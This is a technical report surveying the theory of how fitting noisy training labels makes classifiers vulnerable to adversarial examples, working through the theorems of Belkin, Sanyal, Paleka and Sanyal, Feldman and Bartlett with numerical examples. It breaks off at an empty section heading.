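# Label noise, memorization and interpolation as a source of adversarial vulnerability

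## What it means to fit a wrong label, and why that could create adversarial examples

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data. It is hard to avoid because people label images by the thousand, and some photographs of cats end up labeled "dog". A modern neural network has enough adjustable parameters to reproduce every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, and often still classifies new images well. However, such networks fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed by a small perturbation chosen to make the model err. In an image, the change can be too slight for a person to see.

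Since about 2018, several researchers have proposed that fitting wrong labels is one cause of adversarial examples. A model that has fitted a wrong label gives a wrong answer at that training point, and perhaps in a small region around it. Few test inputs fall in that region, so accuracy on ordinary data barely drops. But many more may lie close enough for an attacker to move them into it with a small change. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, analyzed classifiers that fit noisy data perfectly and suggested that their analysis might explain adversarial examples. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, formalized the idea as a theorem and tested it on neural networks.

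### Two ways of counting errors

Let $x$ be an input, $f^*(x)$ its true label and $f(x)$ the label that a classifier $f$ predicts. The standard risk is the expected error on unperturbed test inputs, which for a classifier means the probability of a wrong prediction:

$$R(f) = \Pr_x\,[\,f(x) \neq f^*(x)\,].$$

The adversarial risk is the expected error when an attacker may move each test input by up to $\rho$. The number $\rho$ is the perturbation budget, the largest allowed size of the perturbation in a stated norm. Under the Euclidean norm it limits the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one. Under the maximum norm, written $\ell_\infty$, it limits the change to any single coordinate, so that every pixel of an image may shift a little at once. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, define the adversarial risk of a classifier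 as

$$R_\rho(f) = \Pr_x\,[\,\text{there is a } z \text{ with } \|z-x\| \le \rho \text{ and } f(z) \neq f^*(x)\,].$$

The formula compares the prediction at the perturbed point $z$ with the true label of the original point $x$. This assumes that a small perturbation does not change what the picture shows, which can fail near a boundary between classes. For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and the true label changes at 0.5. With $\rho = 0.02$, even a perfect classifier has an adversarial risk of 4% without any label noise, because every input within 0.02 of the boundary can cross it. When the classes are far enough apart, the adversarial risk is the probability that a wrongly classified point lies within $\rho$ of the test input. Since $z$ may equal $x$, the adversarial risk is never smaller than the standard risk.

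### Wrong labels and the networks that fit them

The label noise rate $\eta$ is the probability that a training label is wrong. It does not specify which labels are wrong. Under uniform label noise, every training label flips with the same probability, and most theorems assume this because it is easy to analyse. Human label noise consists of annotators' mistakes, which may be spread unevenly over the data. An attacker who can tamper with the training set may instead choose which labels to flip, which is a form of data poisoning.

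A model interpolates when it fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed how easily neural networks do this. The researchers replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones, so the labels had no relation to the images. A version of the Inception network still reached 100% training accuracy, while its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, and again without regularization (techniques that limit overfitting), the same network reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the researchers fitted about a million random labels with 95.2% training accuracy.

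A standard explanation of why learning works comes from classical theory, which guarantees that training error is a good guide to test error when the class of available models is too limited to fit arbitrary data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the random-label experiment rules out this explanation for these networks, because they can fit arbitrary data and still do well on natural images.

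Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with only a share of the labels corrupted. The networks fitted every corrupted training set perfectly, but test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, up to 90%, the error rate of guessing. The experiment showed that a network can fit the noise and still pick up whatever signal remains. Later papers sometimes overstate this result. Paleka and Sanyal, for example, summarize it as memorization of noise "without increased test error".

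Benign overfitting means interpolating noisy labels while the standard risk still approaches the best possible. Theorists have proved that it occurs in some linear models, but it is not a general property of interpolation. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, compared five learning methods on one artificial task with 4,096 training examples and labels that were wrong 15% of the time on average. All five fitted the noise almost completely. The test labels were equally noisy, so even an ideal classifier would err 15% of the time. A random forest's error rate was within half a percentage point of that ideal, while a nearest-neighbour rule's was 12.5 points higher and a full-depth decision tree's was 13.1 points higher.

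Methods with the same training error can therefore behave very differently between the training points because they have different inductive biases. An inductive bias is the tendency of a model class and training method to choose some fitting functions over others. For example, in linear regression with more features than examples, infinitely many linear models can fit the data exactly. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, converges to one of small norm. The model with the smallest Euclidean norm among those that fit the data exactly is called the minimum-norm interpolator. Inductive bias also matters for robustness because it determines how far the influence of a wrong label spreads.

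### A mislabelled cat and a rare dog

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that a learning method often cannot avoid fitting wrong labels without losing accuracy.

Suppose a training set contains a photograph of an odd-looking cat mislabelled "dog" and a correctly labelled photograph of a dog from an unusual breed that appears nowhere else in the set. The dog is an atypical example, meaning a correctly labelled example from a rare subgroup, which the rest of the data does little to predict. Both images are labelled "dog" and neither resembles the other dogs, so nothing in the remaining data shows a learning algorithm which label is wrong.

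Feldman modelled each class as a mixture of many subpopulations with a long tail, meaning that rare subpopulations together make up a substantial part of the data. In a training set of $n$ examples, some of them appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation has a true frequency of around $1/n$, fitting its single example is likely to improve predictions on all its future members. If it is far rarer, fitting the example gains almost nothing. One specimen does not reveal which case applies, so an algorithm that wants the useful examples has to fit the useless ones too. In the simplest version of the model, with correct labels, the expected error satisfies

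$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of single examples left unfitted}],$$

where $\tau_1$ depends only on $n$ and on how the frequencies are distributed. Feldman worked out an example with 50,000 samples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies fall off as $1, 1/2, 1/3$ and so on. About 17% of the samples are then the only one of their kind, and an algorithm that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

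Feldman's theory justifies fitting some wrong labels but not others. When an example has no similar ones in the training set and its label is more likely to be right than any alternative, fitting that label is the best policy, even though it sometimes means memorizing an error. But if an ordinary tabby is labelled "dog" and hundreds of similar tabbies are labelled "cat", the other labels reveal the mistake, and fitting it is unnecessary and can do harm. A network that interpolates fits both kinds of wrong label.

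To make "memorize" precise, Feldman defined a memorization score: how much likelier a model is to get a training example right when that example is in the training set than when it is left out. For a training algorithm $A$, a training set $S$ and its $i$-th example $(x_i, y_i)$,

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(S)}[f(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim A(S \setminus i)}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $S \setminus i$ is the training set without that example and the probabilities run over the randomness of training. "Right" here means agreement with the recorded label, even when that label is wrong. A typical dog scores near 0, because the other dogs suffice to predict it. The rare dog and the mislabelled cat can both score near 1.

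Computing the score directly would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated a closely related score by training thousands of models on random subsets containing 70% of the data and comparing, for each example, the models that had seen it with those that had not. About 32% of ImageNet's training examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. On inspection, the high-scoring examples were a mixture of atypical examples, outliers and mislabelled ones, as the theory predicts, so the score alone cannot measure label noise.

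Some methods can still separate mislabelled examples from rare ones. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting (2022)* studies a model that first fits one part of the data perfectly and then continues training on another part. Its theorems show that, in a simplified setting, the model eventually forgets both kinds of example but forgets the mislabelled ones much faster. Standard training ignores this difference and fits both, but the effects on robustness differ. The label fitted around the mislabelled cat is wrong, whereas the one fitted around the rare dog is correct and does damage only if animals of another class lie within reach of a small perturbation. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticize existing work on memorization for too often conflating the two.

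### One flipped label among a hundred

In a simple one-dimensional example, inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the true label is 0 everywhere. The training set has 100 evenly spaced points, at 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. One of them, well away from the ends, is wrongly labelled 1. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point.

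Every input nearer to the mislabelled point than to its neighbours gets the wrong label. These inputs form an interval of width 0.01, so the standard risk is 1%. An attacker with budget $\rho$ can also cause errors on every input within $\rho$ of either edge of that interval, which gives an adversarial risk of $0.01 + 2\rho$. That is 5% for $\rho = 0.02$ and 11% for $\rho = 0.05$. Ten wrong labels at regular intervals (the 5th, 15th, 25th point and so on) give a standard risk of 10% and, with $\rho = 0.05$, an adversarial risk of 100%.

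Larger training sets increase this vulnerability. If $\rho$ stays at 0.02 and each label is flipped independently with probability 1%, an input is safe only if every training point whose territory the attacker can reach has a correct label. With 100 training points, the attacker can reach five territories, and the chance that at least one has a wrong label is $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 5%. With 1,000 training points, the attacker can reach 41 territories and the chance is about 34%. With 10,000, the attacker can reach 401 and the chance is about 98%. The expected standard risk is 1% in all three cases.

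The nearest-neighbour rule's standard risk never falls below the noise rate, so it is not an instance of benign overfitting. Sanyal and colleagues describe a more extreme classifier that predicts the true label everywhere except exactly at the mislabelled training points. Its standard risk is zero because single points have zero probability. Yet with $\rho = 0.02$, its adversarial risk is still 4% for one wrong label, and again about 98% for 10,000 training points with 1% noise.

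Neural networks compute continuous scores before they output a label. The Lipschitz constant of a score is the largest ratio of the change in the score to the change in the input. If a score is 0 at a correctly labelled point and 1 at a wrongly labelled neighbour 0.01 away, its Lipschitz constant must be at least 100. Fitting the wrong label therefore forces the score to be steep somewhere between the two points, and a small change to an input there can change the score a great deal.

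The example is unrealistic in having only one dimension. The covering number of a set is the fewest balls of a given radius needed to cover it. For the interval from 0 to 1 and a radius of 0.02, it is 25, so a few dozen well-placed wrong labels can make every input vulnerable. For a ten-dimensional cube under the maximum norm, it is $25^{10}$, about 95 trillion, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. If each wrong label affected only nearby inputs, as in the example, a realistic number of them could leave most of such a space unaffected.

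### Three claims of different strength

The weakest claim in this literature is that fitting label noise creates some adversarial examples. When the classes are well separated, this follows almost immediately from the definitions, because any correctly classified test input within $\rho$ of a mislabeled training point that the model has fitted can be perturbed to that point, which the model misclassifies. The claim does not include an estimate of how many such inputs there are.

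A stronger claim is that fitted noise makes a large share of all inputs vulnerable. In one dimension, a high density of training points is enough for this to hold. In general, this requires either a training set that is large enough relative to the covering number, as in the known theorems about arbitrary interpolating classifiers, or an inductive bias that spreads the effect of each wrong label well beyond its immediate surroundings. Paleka and Sanyal acknowledge that their theorem, which assumes nothing about inductive bias, cannot explain why noise so strongly affects real networks at ordinary sample sizes.

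The strongest claim is that fitted noise explains most of the vulnerability of the networks people use in practice. It does not follow from the other two claims, because fitted noise could be enough to make a classifier fragile while real networks are also fragile for other reasons. Sanyal and colleagues, who did much to establish the link between label noise and vulnerability, reject this claim. They state that removing noisy labels does not by itself produce a robust model, and that the way networks represent their inputs is another cause.

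Evidence on this last claim comes partly from adversarial training, which aims to make a model robust by training it on inputs perturbed to raise the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce). Sanyal and colleagues found that networks trained this way leave some wrong labels unfitted, as one would expect if fitting them reduces robustness. Adversarial training also leads to robust overfitting, in which adversarial test error rises late in training while training error keeps falling. Late fitting of wrong labels is one candidate cause. Neither observation shows whether the role of label noise is large or modest. A more direct test is to correct the labels of a benchmark, retrain the network, and measure how much of the adversarial risk remains.

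## Proofs that any classifier fitting noisy labels is vulnerable

Three theorems published between 2018 and 2023 show that fitting label noise can make a large share of all inputs vulnerable. They apply to any interpolating classifier, however it was trained. In each proof, small balls cover the inputs, and the training set is large enough that every ball contains a mislabelled point. Because the classifier fits the wrong labels, an attacker can cause an error on any input by moving it to the mislabelled point in its ball. The theorems make different assumptions about the data and require different amounts of it, which determines whether they apply to real image datasets.

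### Errors that are rare but close to everything

Belkin and colleagues studied a setting where the same input can carry either of two labels. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the label of $x$ is 1. The best possible classifier $f^*$ predicts 1 when $p(x)$ is above one half and 0 otherwise, and a training label counts as wrong if it differs from $f^*(x)$.

Their theorem has three assumptions. The inputs fill a closed and bounded region of $d$-dimensional space, with positive density everywhere in it. Wrong labels can occur anywhere, so $p(x)$ is never exactly 0 or 1. Finally, the classifier $f_n$, trained on $n$ examples, interpolates and is also consistent, which means that the probability of the set

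$$A_n = \{x : f_n(x) \neq f^*(x)\}$$

goes to zero as $n$ grows. A consistent interpolating classifier is a case of benign overfitting.

By the theorem, the errors nevertheless come close to every input. For any distance $\varepsilon > 0$ and any confidence level below 100%, once the training set is large enough, with at least that confidence every point of the region lies within $2\varepsilon$ of $A_n$. If $2\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget $\rho$, the attacker can reach an error from every input. For inputs farther than $\rho$ from the boundary between the classes, that error is an adversarial example.

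To prove this, we cover the region with finitely many balls of radius $\varepsilon$. For each ball, there is a positive probability that the next training example lands in it with a wrong label. Since there are finitely many balls, the smallest of these probabilities is also positive, and with enough examples every ball will very probably contain a wrongly labelled one. An interpolating classifier disagrees with $f^*$ at each such point. Any input is within $\varepsilon$ of the centre of some ball, and that centre is within $\varepsilon$ of a wrongly labelled example, so every input is within $2\varepsilon$ of an error. The proof does not use consistency, but consistency shows that errors can be close to every input while their total probability is negligible.

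Belkin and colleagues constructed classifiers that are consistent and also interpolate. One method averages the labels of the $k$ nearest training points, with weights that grow without limit as the distance to a training point goes to zero. The method interpolates because a training point's own label outweighs all others exactly at that point, but a short distance away the other neighbours together outweigh it. For example, suppose the weight is one divided by the distance, one of 100 neighbours has a wrong label, and the other 99 are correctly labelled and all lie at distance $R$ from the point being classified. The wrong label then determines the prediction only within $R/99$ of its own training point. In three dimensions, that region has about a millionth of the volume of a ball of radius $R$.

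Belkin and colleagues call such a region a "basin of attraction". They suggest that these basins explain why random noise added to an image rarely changes a network's prediction, while a targeted search easily finds an error. Random noise would have to land in a very small set by chance, but an optimization method moves towards it. They also cite an older result that the prediction of a related method, the Hilbert kernel estimate, is wrong infinitely many times at any fixed input as training data accumulate, even when the true function is constant.

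The theorem does not specify how much data is needed for its result to hold. The smallest probability in the proof depends on how thinly the data and the noise are spread, and it could be so small that no real training set would be large enough.

### Counting wrong labels ball by ball

Sanyal and colleagues gave a figure by assuming more about the data. Their Theorem 1 assumes that $K$ balls, possibly overlapping, together contain at least a share $c_1$ of the data. Each ball contains at least a share $c_2/K$, where $c_2 \le c_1$, and all inputs within a ball have the same true label. The balls have radius $\rho/2$, where $\rho$ is the attacker's budget, as elsewhere in this report. Their paper instead uses $\rho$ for the radius and $2\rho$ for the budget.

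Under uniform label noise with rate $\eta$, suppose the number of training examples $m$ satisfies

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{K}{\eta\, c_2}\,\log\frac{K}{\delta}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, every interpolating classifier $f$ has

$$R_\rho(f) \ge c_1.$$

The proof takes a few lines. A random training example falls in a given ball and gets a wrong label with probability at least $\eta c_2/K$. The chance that none of the $m$ examples does so is therefore at most

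$$\left(1-\frac{\eta c_2}{K}\right)^m \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{\eta c_2 m}{K}\right),$$

which is at most $\delta/K$ when $m$ is as large as the theorem requires. Adding up these chances over all $K$ balls shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every ball contains a wrong label. Two points in the same ball are at most $\rho$ apart, so the attacker can move any input in a ball onto the mislabelled point in it. The classifier predicts the wrong label there. Both points belong to the same class, so the prediction is also wrong for the original input.

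For example, suppose the data lie in 100 equally likely balls, each containing one class, and 1% of labels are wrong. For 95% confidence, the formula gives

$$m \ge \frac{100}{0.01}\,\log\frac{100}{0.05} \approx 76{,}000.$$

A training set of this size contains about 760 wrong labels, or 7.6 per ball on average. The average needs to be this high because wrong labels fall at random and some balls receive few. A given ball has a chance of about 1 in 2,000 of receiving none, so the chance that at least one of the 100 balls receives none is about 5%.

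Most inputs are vulnerable well before the training set reaches 76,000 examples, the size at which all the balls are very likely to contain a wrong label. With 10,000 examples, there is one wrong label per ball on average, and a given ball contains at least one with probability 63%. Any interpolating classifier then has an expected adversarial risk of at least 63%. With 1,000 examples, this lower bound is still about 10%.

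The number of balls matters most, and it depends on how concentrated the data are. Sanyal and colleagues give the example of well-separated classes, each a truncated Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud with its outer part cut off). If each cloud fits into one ball, ten equally common classes with 1% label noise need only about 5,300 examples. More concentrated data also fit into smaller balls, so smaller perturbations can do the same damage.

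The proof uses interpolation only at the mislabelled points. If a classifier fitted a random half of the wrong labels, the argument would still apply, but with half the noise rate, so it would need twice the data. The argument would not apply to a classifier that fitted none of them.

Sanyal and colleagues constructed a case in which leaving the noise unfitted removes the vulnerability. Inputs lie in short intervals around certain whole numbers, such as 2.75 to 3.25. The true label is 1 if the nearest whole number, written in binary, has an odd number of 1s in certain hidden positions. A parity classifier applies a rule of this form to the rounded input, so it gives the same answer throughout each interval and cannot fit every label in an interval that contains both correct and wrong ones. Given enough data, a majority vote within each interval recovers the true labels, and solving linear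 equations recovers the hidden positions. The resulting classifier has zero standard risk and zero adversarial risk for any budget below 1/4.

The alternative is a classifier that predicts 1 on a collection of intervals and 0 elsewhere. It can fit every wrong label by placing a tiny interval, or a tiny gap, around that point. Its standard risk can also be zero, but with enough data, every classifier of this type that fits the noisy labels has an adversarial risk of at least 10%. This holds for any budget, however small, though smaller budgets require more data. The true rule is the same in both cases, so the vulnerability comes entirely from fitting the noise.

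### Removing the assumptions about the data

Two of the assumptions in Theorem 1 are hard to justify for real data: that no ball is nearly empty, and that each ball contains only one class. Paleka and Sanyal criticized both and proved a theorem for two classes that does without them. Their Theorem 2 begins with any region $C$ that contains a share $\mu(C) > 0$ of the data. Let $N$ be its covering number for balls of radius $\rho/2$. Under uniform label noise, if

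$$m \;\ge\; \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every interpolating classifier has

$$R_\rho(f) \;\ge\; \tfrac14\,\mu(C).$$

The factor of a quarter can come from the following argument. We assign each point of $C$ to one of the balls that cover it, which divides $C$ into at most $N$ disjoint pieces. Any two points in the same piece are at most $\rho$ apart. We then discard every piece that contains less than $\mu(C)/(2N)$ of the data. Together the discarded pieces contain less than $\mu(C)/2$, so at least $\mu(C)/2$ remains. Within each remaining piece, we keep only the inputs from the more common class, which make up at least half of that piece. This leaves at least $\mu(C)/4$ of the data, in pieces that each contain a single class and at least $\mu(C)/(4N)$ of the data. By the count from Theorem 1, each piece will probably contain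 a wrong label.

In the example of 100 equally likely balls, with $\eta$ = 1% and $\delta$ = 5%, Theorem 2 gives

$$m \ge \frac{8 \times 100}{0.01}\,\log\frac{200}{0.05} \approx 660{,}000.$$

This is almost nine times what Theorem 1 requires, and it guarantees an adversarial risk of only 25% rather than 100%. Much of the difference comes from loose constants. The short argument above requires about 304,000 examples for the same guarantee.

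The theorem applies to any distribution of inputs, and $C$ can be chosen to suit the amount of data available, which is why Paleka and Sanyal call the bound "adaptive" in a later workshop abstract. Suppose half the data lie in five small balls, divided among them in any proportion, and the other half is so scattered that covering it would take an enormous number of balls. If $C$ is just the five dense balls, then $N = 5$ and $\mu(C) = 1/2$. With 1% noise, about 42,000 examples guarantee an adversarial risk of at least 12.5%.

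Allowing mixed balls makes the theorem more general but less informative about the cause of the vulnerability. Even a perfect classifier is vulnerable near a class boundary, so the classes must be farther apart than the perturbation budget for the bound to be evidence that label noise is the cause. Sanyal and colleagues cite measurements indicating that image classes are this far apart.

Theorems 1 and 2 both assume uniform label noise, which leaves no part of the data free of mistakes. If annotators mislabelled only blurred images, the proofs would apply only to that part of the data. Paleka and Sanyal also prove that uniform noise does nearly as much damage as an adversary could do by choosing which labels to flip at the same rate.

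### The number of samples required for images

In high dimensions, the covering number becomes enormous. MNIST images are small pictures of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, so the set of all possible images is a 784-dimensional cube. Under the maximum norm, a ball of radius 0.1 is a small cube with sides of 0.2. Five of these span the range of one pixel, so $5^{784}$, or about $10^{548}$, cover the whole cube. Paleka and Sanyal give a rougher figure of $10^{784}$. MNIST has 60,000 training images. A larger budget does not help, since the number is still about $10^{472}$ at $\rho$ = 0.3, which is a large change to an MNIST image.

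This calculation makes the theorem look weaker than it is, because the region $C$ only has to contain the data, not every possible image. Nearly all points of the cube are meaningless patterns of grey dots, and images of digits occupy a small part of it. If the data lie near a curved surface of low dimension $k$, the covering number depends mainly on $k$, growing roughly as $(1/\rho)^k$ however many pixels an image has.

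Paleka and Sanyal tested this explanation against the adversarial risk of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with injected label noise. They calculated that the data would need a dimension of less than 2 for Theorem 2 to account for the measured curves. Their inputs give a dimension of about 1.4.

A rough calculation with typical values leads to a similar figure. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With 10% label noise and 95% confidence, Theorem 2 applies to a region containing all the data only if 77 or fewer balls can cover it. A common perturbation budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 per pixel under the maximum norm. Balls of half that radius are 8/255 wide, so 77 are enough to cover a line of length 1, which takes 32, but not a unit square, which takes 1,024. Fewer than two dimensions would therefore have to describe the images, which is implausible because photographs of animals and vehicles differ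 in pose, lighting, colour, background and much else.

The theorems therefore do not explain the vulnerability that researchers observe in image classifiers, even when those researchers add the noise themselves.

A better proof might give the same conclusion with far fewer samples. Alternatively, at ordinary sample sizes, the conclusion might hold for the interpolating classifiers that people actually train but not for all interpolating classifiers.

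### Why no general proof can do much better

Paleka and Sanyal ruled out the first explanation with their Proposition 4, which shows that a classifier can fit all the labels of $1.01^d$ noisy training examples on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, including the wrong ones, and still be robust. For $d$ = 3,072, the number of coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 19 trillion examples.

The reason is that a high-dimensional sphere has an enormous amount of room. Consider again the classifier that errs only at its mislabelled training points, so that an input is vulnerable only within $\rho$ of one of them. On a sphere of radius 1 with inputs spread evenly over it, the share of inputs within a straight-line distance of 1 from a given point is less than $0.87^{d-1}$. For $d$ = 3,072, this is below $10^{-185}$. Even if all 19 trillion labels were wrong, the adversarial risk would be at most

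$$1.9\times 10^{13} \times 10^{-185} < 10^{-170},$$

although the attacker may move each input by half the diameter of the sphere.

The exponential number of samples in Theorem 2 is therefore necessary for some data, which is why Paleka and Sanyal call their results "almost tight" when nothing is assumed about inductive bias. The proposition is compatible with the theorem of Belkin and colleagues, who fix the dimension and let the training set grow without limit. At any fixed dimension, enough data will put a wrong label near every input, but the amount needed can be far more than anyone could collect.

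High dimension can also protect classifiers that come from actual training, even if no training method produces one that is wrong only at isolated points. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (2021) reports experiments with linear classifiers trained adversarially on 50 examples, 10% of which had wrong labels. When the classes moved apart fast enough as the dimension increased, the adversarial risk fell steadily towards 10%, the lowest possible value when the test labels contain the same amount of noise. These results don't contradict Theorems 1 and 2, which require far more than 50 examples in a high-dimensional space.

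These cases show that interpolating noise does not always make a classifier vulnerable at realistic sample sizes. If label noise does much harm to image classifiers, the explanation must involve the particular way they fit wrong labels.

### How inductive bias could close the gap

Paleka and Sanyal use the second explanation to answer the sample-size problem. The classifier in Proposition 4 confines each error to a single point, while a neural network may have to misclassify a much larger region to fit the same wrong label. If so, far fewer wrong labels are enough to make most inputs vulnerable.

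A larger region need not raise the standard risk by much. Belkin and colleagues, for example, describe simplicial interpolation, which divides the space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) with training points at the corners. Within each simplex, it interpolates the corner labels linearly and predicts 1 wherever the result is above one half. Suppose one corner is wrongly labelled 1 and the others are correctly labelled 0. The method then mislabels a half-size copy of the simplex, which reaches halfway along every edge from the bad corner. In $d$ dimensions this copy fills only $1/2^d$ of the simplex's volume. For $d$ = 10 that is less than 0.1%, while the nearest-neighbour rule mislabels about a tenth.

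In a regular simplex with $d$ = 10, an attacker who starts at the centre reaches the nearest error 45% of the way to the mislabelled corner. This method therefore requires roughly half the perturbation needed against a classifier that errs only at the corner, even though almost no test inputs fall in the misclassified region.

The counting argument still fails for images when the distance is halved. In the MNIST cube, doubling the radius of the balls from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the number required from about $10^{548}$ to about $10^{374}$. Wrong regions that are just somewhat larger balls would therefore barely help. For the argument to work, they would have to extend a long way in the directions where the data lie.

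Theorem 7 of Paleka and Sanyal describes regions that do this, using an artificial class of classifiers whose wrong regions are shaped like the letter T. To see why the shape matters, consider a simplified case in which all the data lie along a horizontal line of length 1 in the plane. The classifier fits a wrong label with a thin vertical stem that crosses the line at the mislabelled point and ends 0.02 above it in a horizontal bar of length 0.2. The bar contains no data, and the stem contains almost none, so the standard risk is close to zero.

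An attacker with a budget of 0.02 can move any input beneath the bar up into it, so one wrong label makes 20% of all inputs vulnerable. If the classifier erred only at the mislabelled point, 4% would be vulnerable. Five suitably placed wrong labels would make every input vulnerable. The damage depends on the length of the bar, which cannot be measured with standard test data because no test input lies in the bar.

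The inductive bias in such an example is the restriction to T-shaped regions. A learner that could choose any region would leave out the bar, which does not help fit the label. The theorem thus proves that inductive bias can make a given amount of label noise more harmful, but not that neural networks have such a bias.

The strength of the result also differs between the main text and the appendix. Paleka and Sanyal state in the main text that the adversarial risk is at least some positive constant, but in the appendix they prove a lower bound proportional to $\gamma$, a parameter of the construction. The two statements agree if $\gamma$ is fixed, but if $\gamma$ shrinks, the proven lower bound shrinks with it.

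For neural networks, Paleka and Sanyal offer a conjecture and some experiments with small networks on synthetic data. The conjecture covers networks with one hidden layer, a single layer of computing units between the input and the output. If the layer has $k$ units and the inputs have $d$ dimensions, they conjecture that a number of noisy examples polynomial in $k$ and $d$ is enough to force substantial adversarial risk. A polynomial such as $kd$ or $k^2d^3$ grows far more slowly than the exponential number in the general theorem, so a proof with a small enough polynomial could make the result apply to real training sets.

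However, the conjecture leaves the polynomial unspecified. If the polynomial is large, the claim that every interpolating network is vulnerable holds only because there are almost certainly no interpolating networks. As Belkin and colleagues point out, a class of functions that can fit noisy labels generally has to become richer as the training set grows. For a fixed number of units $k$ and fixed $d$, the number of labellings that the network can produce on $m$ points grows only as a power of $m$, while the number of likely noise patterns grows exponentially. Once $m$ is well above roughly $kd/\eta$, ignoring logarithmic factors, it is very unlikely that any such network fits the training set.

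For example, with 1,000 hidden units, MNIST's 784 pixels and 10% noise, $kd/\eta$ is about 8 million. A useful version of the conjecture would have to guarantee adversarial risk with considerably fewer examples than that, at a sample size where the network can still fit the noise. A proof for MNIST would have to work with its 60,000 training examples.

No proof or refutation of the conjecture appears to have been published. In their later workshop abstract, Paleka and Sanyal still only "postulate" that the biases of neural networks drastically reduce the amount of data required, and call for further work. Theorists have since proved lower bounds in other settings. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that fitting noise greatly increases the adversarial risk of specific models, and *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in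 regression* (2026) proves a lower bound for all interpolating methods in regression, where the model predicts a number rather than a class.

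## Linear models in which overfitting is harmless until the input is perturbed

In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero converges to the minimum-norm interpolator. Theorists know this inductive bias exactly, so they can calculate how much fitted noise harms this one model instead of looking for a bound that covers every interpolating classifier.

The labels here are numbers. An input $x$ has the true value $x\cdot\theta^*$, where $\theta^*$ is the vector of true weights, and its recorded label differs from that value by a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. Every label is therefore slightly wrong. For a model with fitted weights $\hat\theta$, both risks measure squared error:

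$$\text{standard risk} = \mathbb{E}\,(x\cdot\hat\theta - x\cdot\theta^*)^2, \qquad \text{adversarial risk} = \mathbb{E}\max_{\|u\|\le\rho}\big((x+u)\cdot\hat\theta - x\cdot\theta^*\big)^2.$$

The norm is Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

### How weak features absorb the noise

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm interpolator can fit noisy labels exactly and still have a standard risk close to zero. This requires a few strong features, which carry the signal, and a very large number of weak ones, which vary little from input to input.

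Suppose the label of one training input is too high by 1. To fit that label, a linear model has to change its weights so that its prediction at that input rises by 1, and the smallest such change points in the direction of the input. If thousands of weak features make up most of the input's length, the change is spread thinly over them in a pattern specific to that input. Other inputs almost never share this pattern, so their predictions stay almost the same.

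Two extreme cases, both with equally strong features, show why the mixture matters. With as many features as examples, the model has no extra features across which to spread the noise, and the standard risk stays above a constant. With 100,000 features and 1,000 examples, the model can spread the noise thinly, but it recovers on average only 1% of the squared length of the true weights.

Bartlett and colleagues describe the right mixture with two versions of effective rank. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the features, after a rotation that makes the features uncorrelated. Set aside the $k$ strongest, and let $T_k$ be the total variance of the rest. The effective rank is roughly the number of equally strong features to which the remaining ones amount:

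$$r_k = \frac{T_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{T_k^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\cdots}.$$

If the remaining features all have the same variance, both numbers equal their count. If one of them dominates, both are close to 1.

Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a certain constant times the number of examples $n$. The features up to $k^*$ count as strong and the rest as weak. As long as $k^*$ is small compared with $n$, the noise adds an amount to the standard risk that is, up to constant factors,

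$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

The first term is the usual error from estimating $k^*$ weights from $n$ noisy examples. The second is the noise that the weak features add to new predictions, and it is small when the weak features far outnumber the examples. The model must also keep the signal, which it does when $r_0/n$ is small, meaning that the total variance of all features is small compared with $n$ times the variance of the strongest. Overfitting is benign if $r_0/n$, $k^*/n$ and $n/R_{k^*}$ all go to zero.

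These requirements are hard to meet together, because the weak features must be numerous but their total variance must be small. If there are infinitely many features with fixed variances, very few patterns of variance qualify. Among variances of the form $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, only those with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$ do. Far more patterns qualify when the number of features is finite and grows faster than $n$. For example, the variances can fall exponentially if every feature also has the same small amount of extra variance. Bartlett and colleagues regard this finite case as the typical one.

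### A worked example

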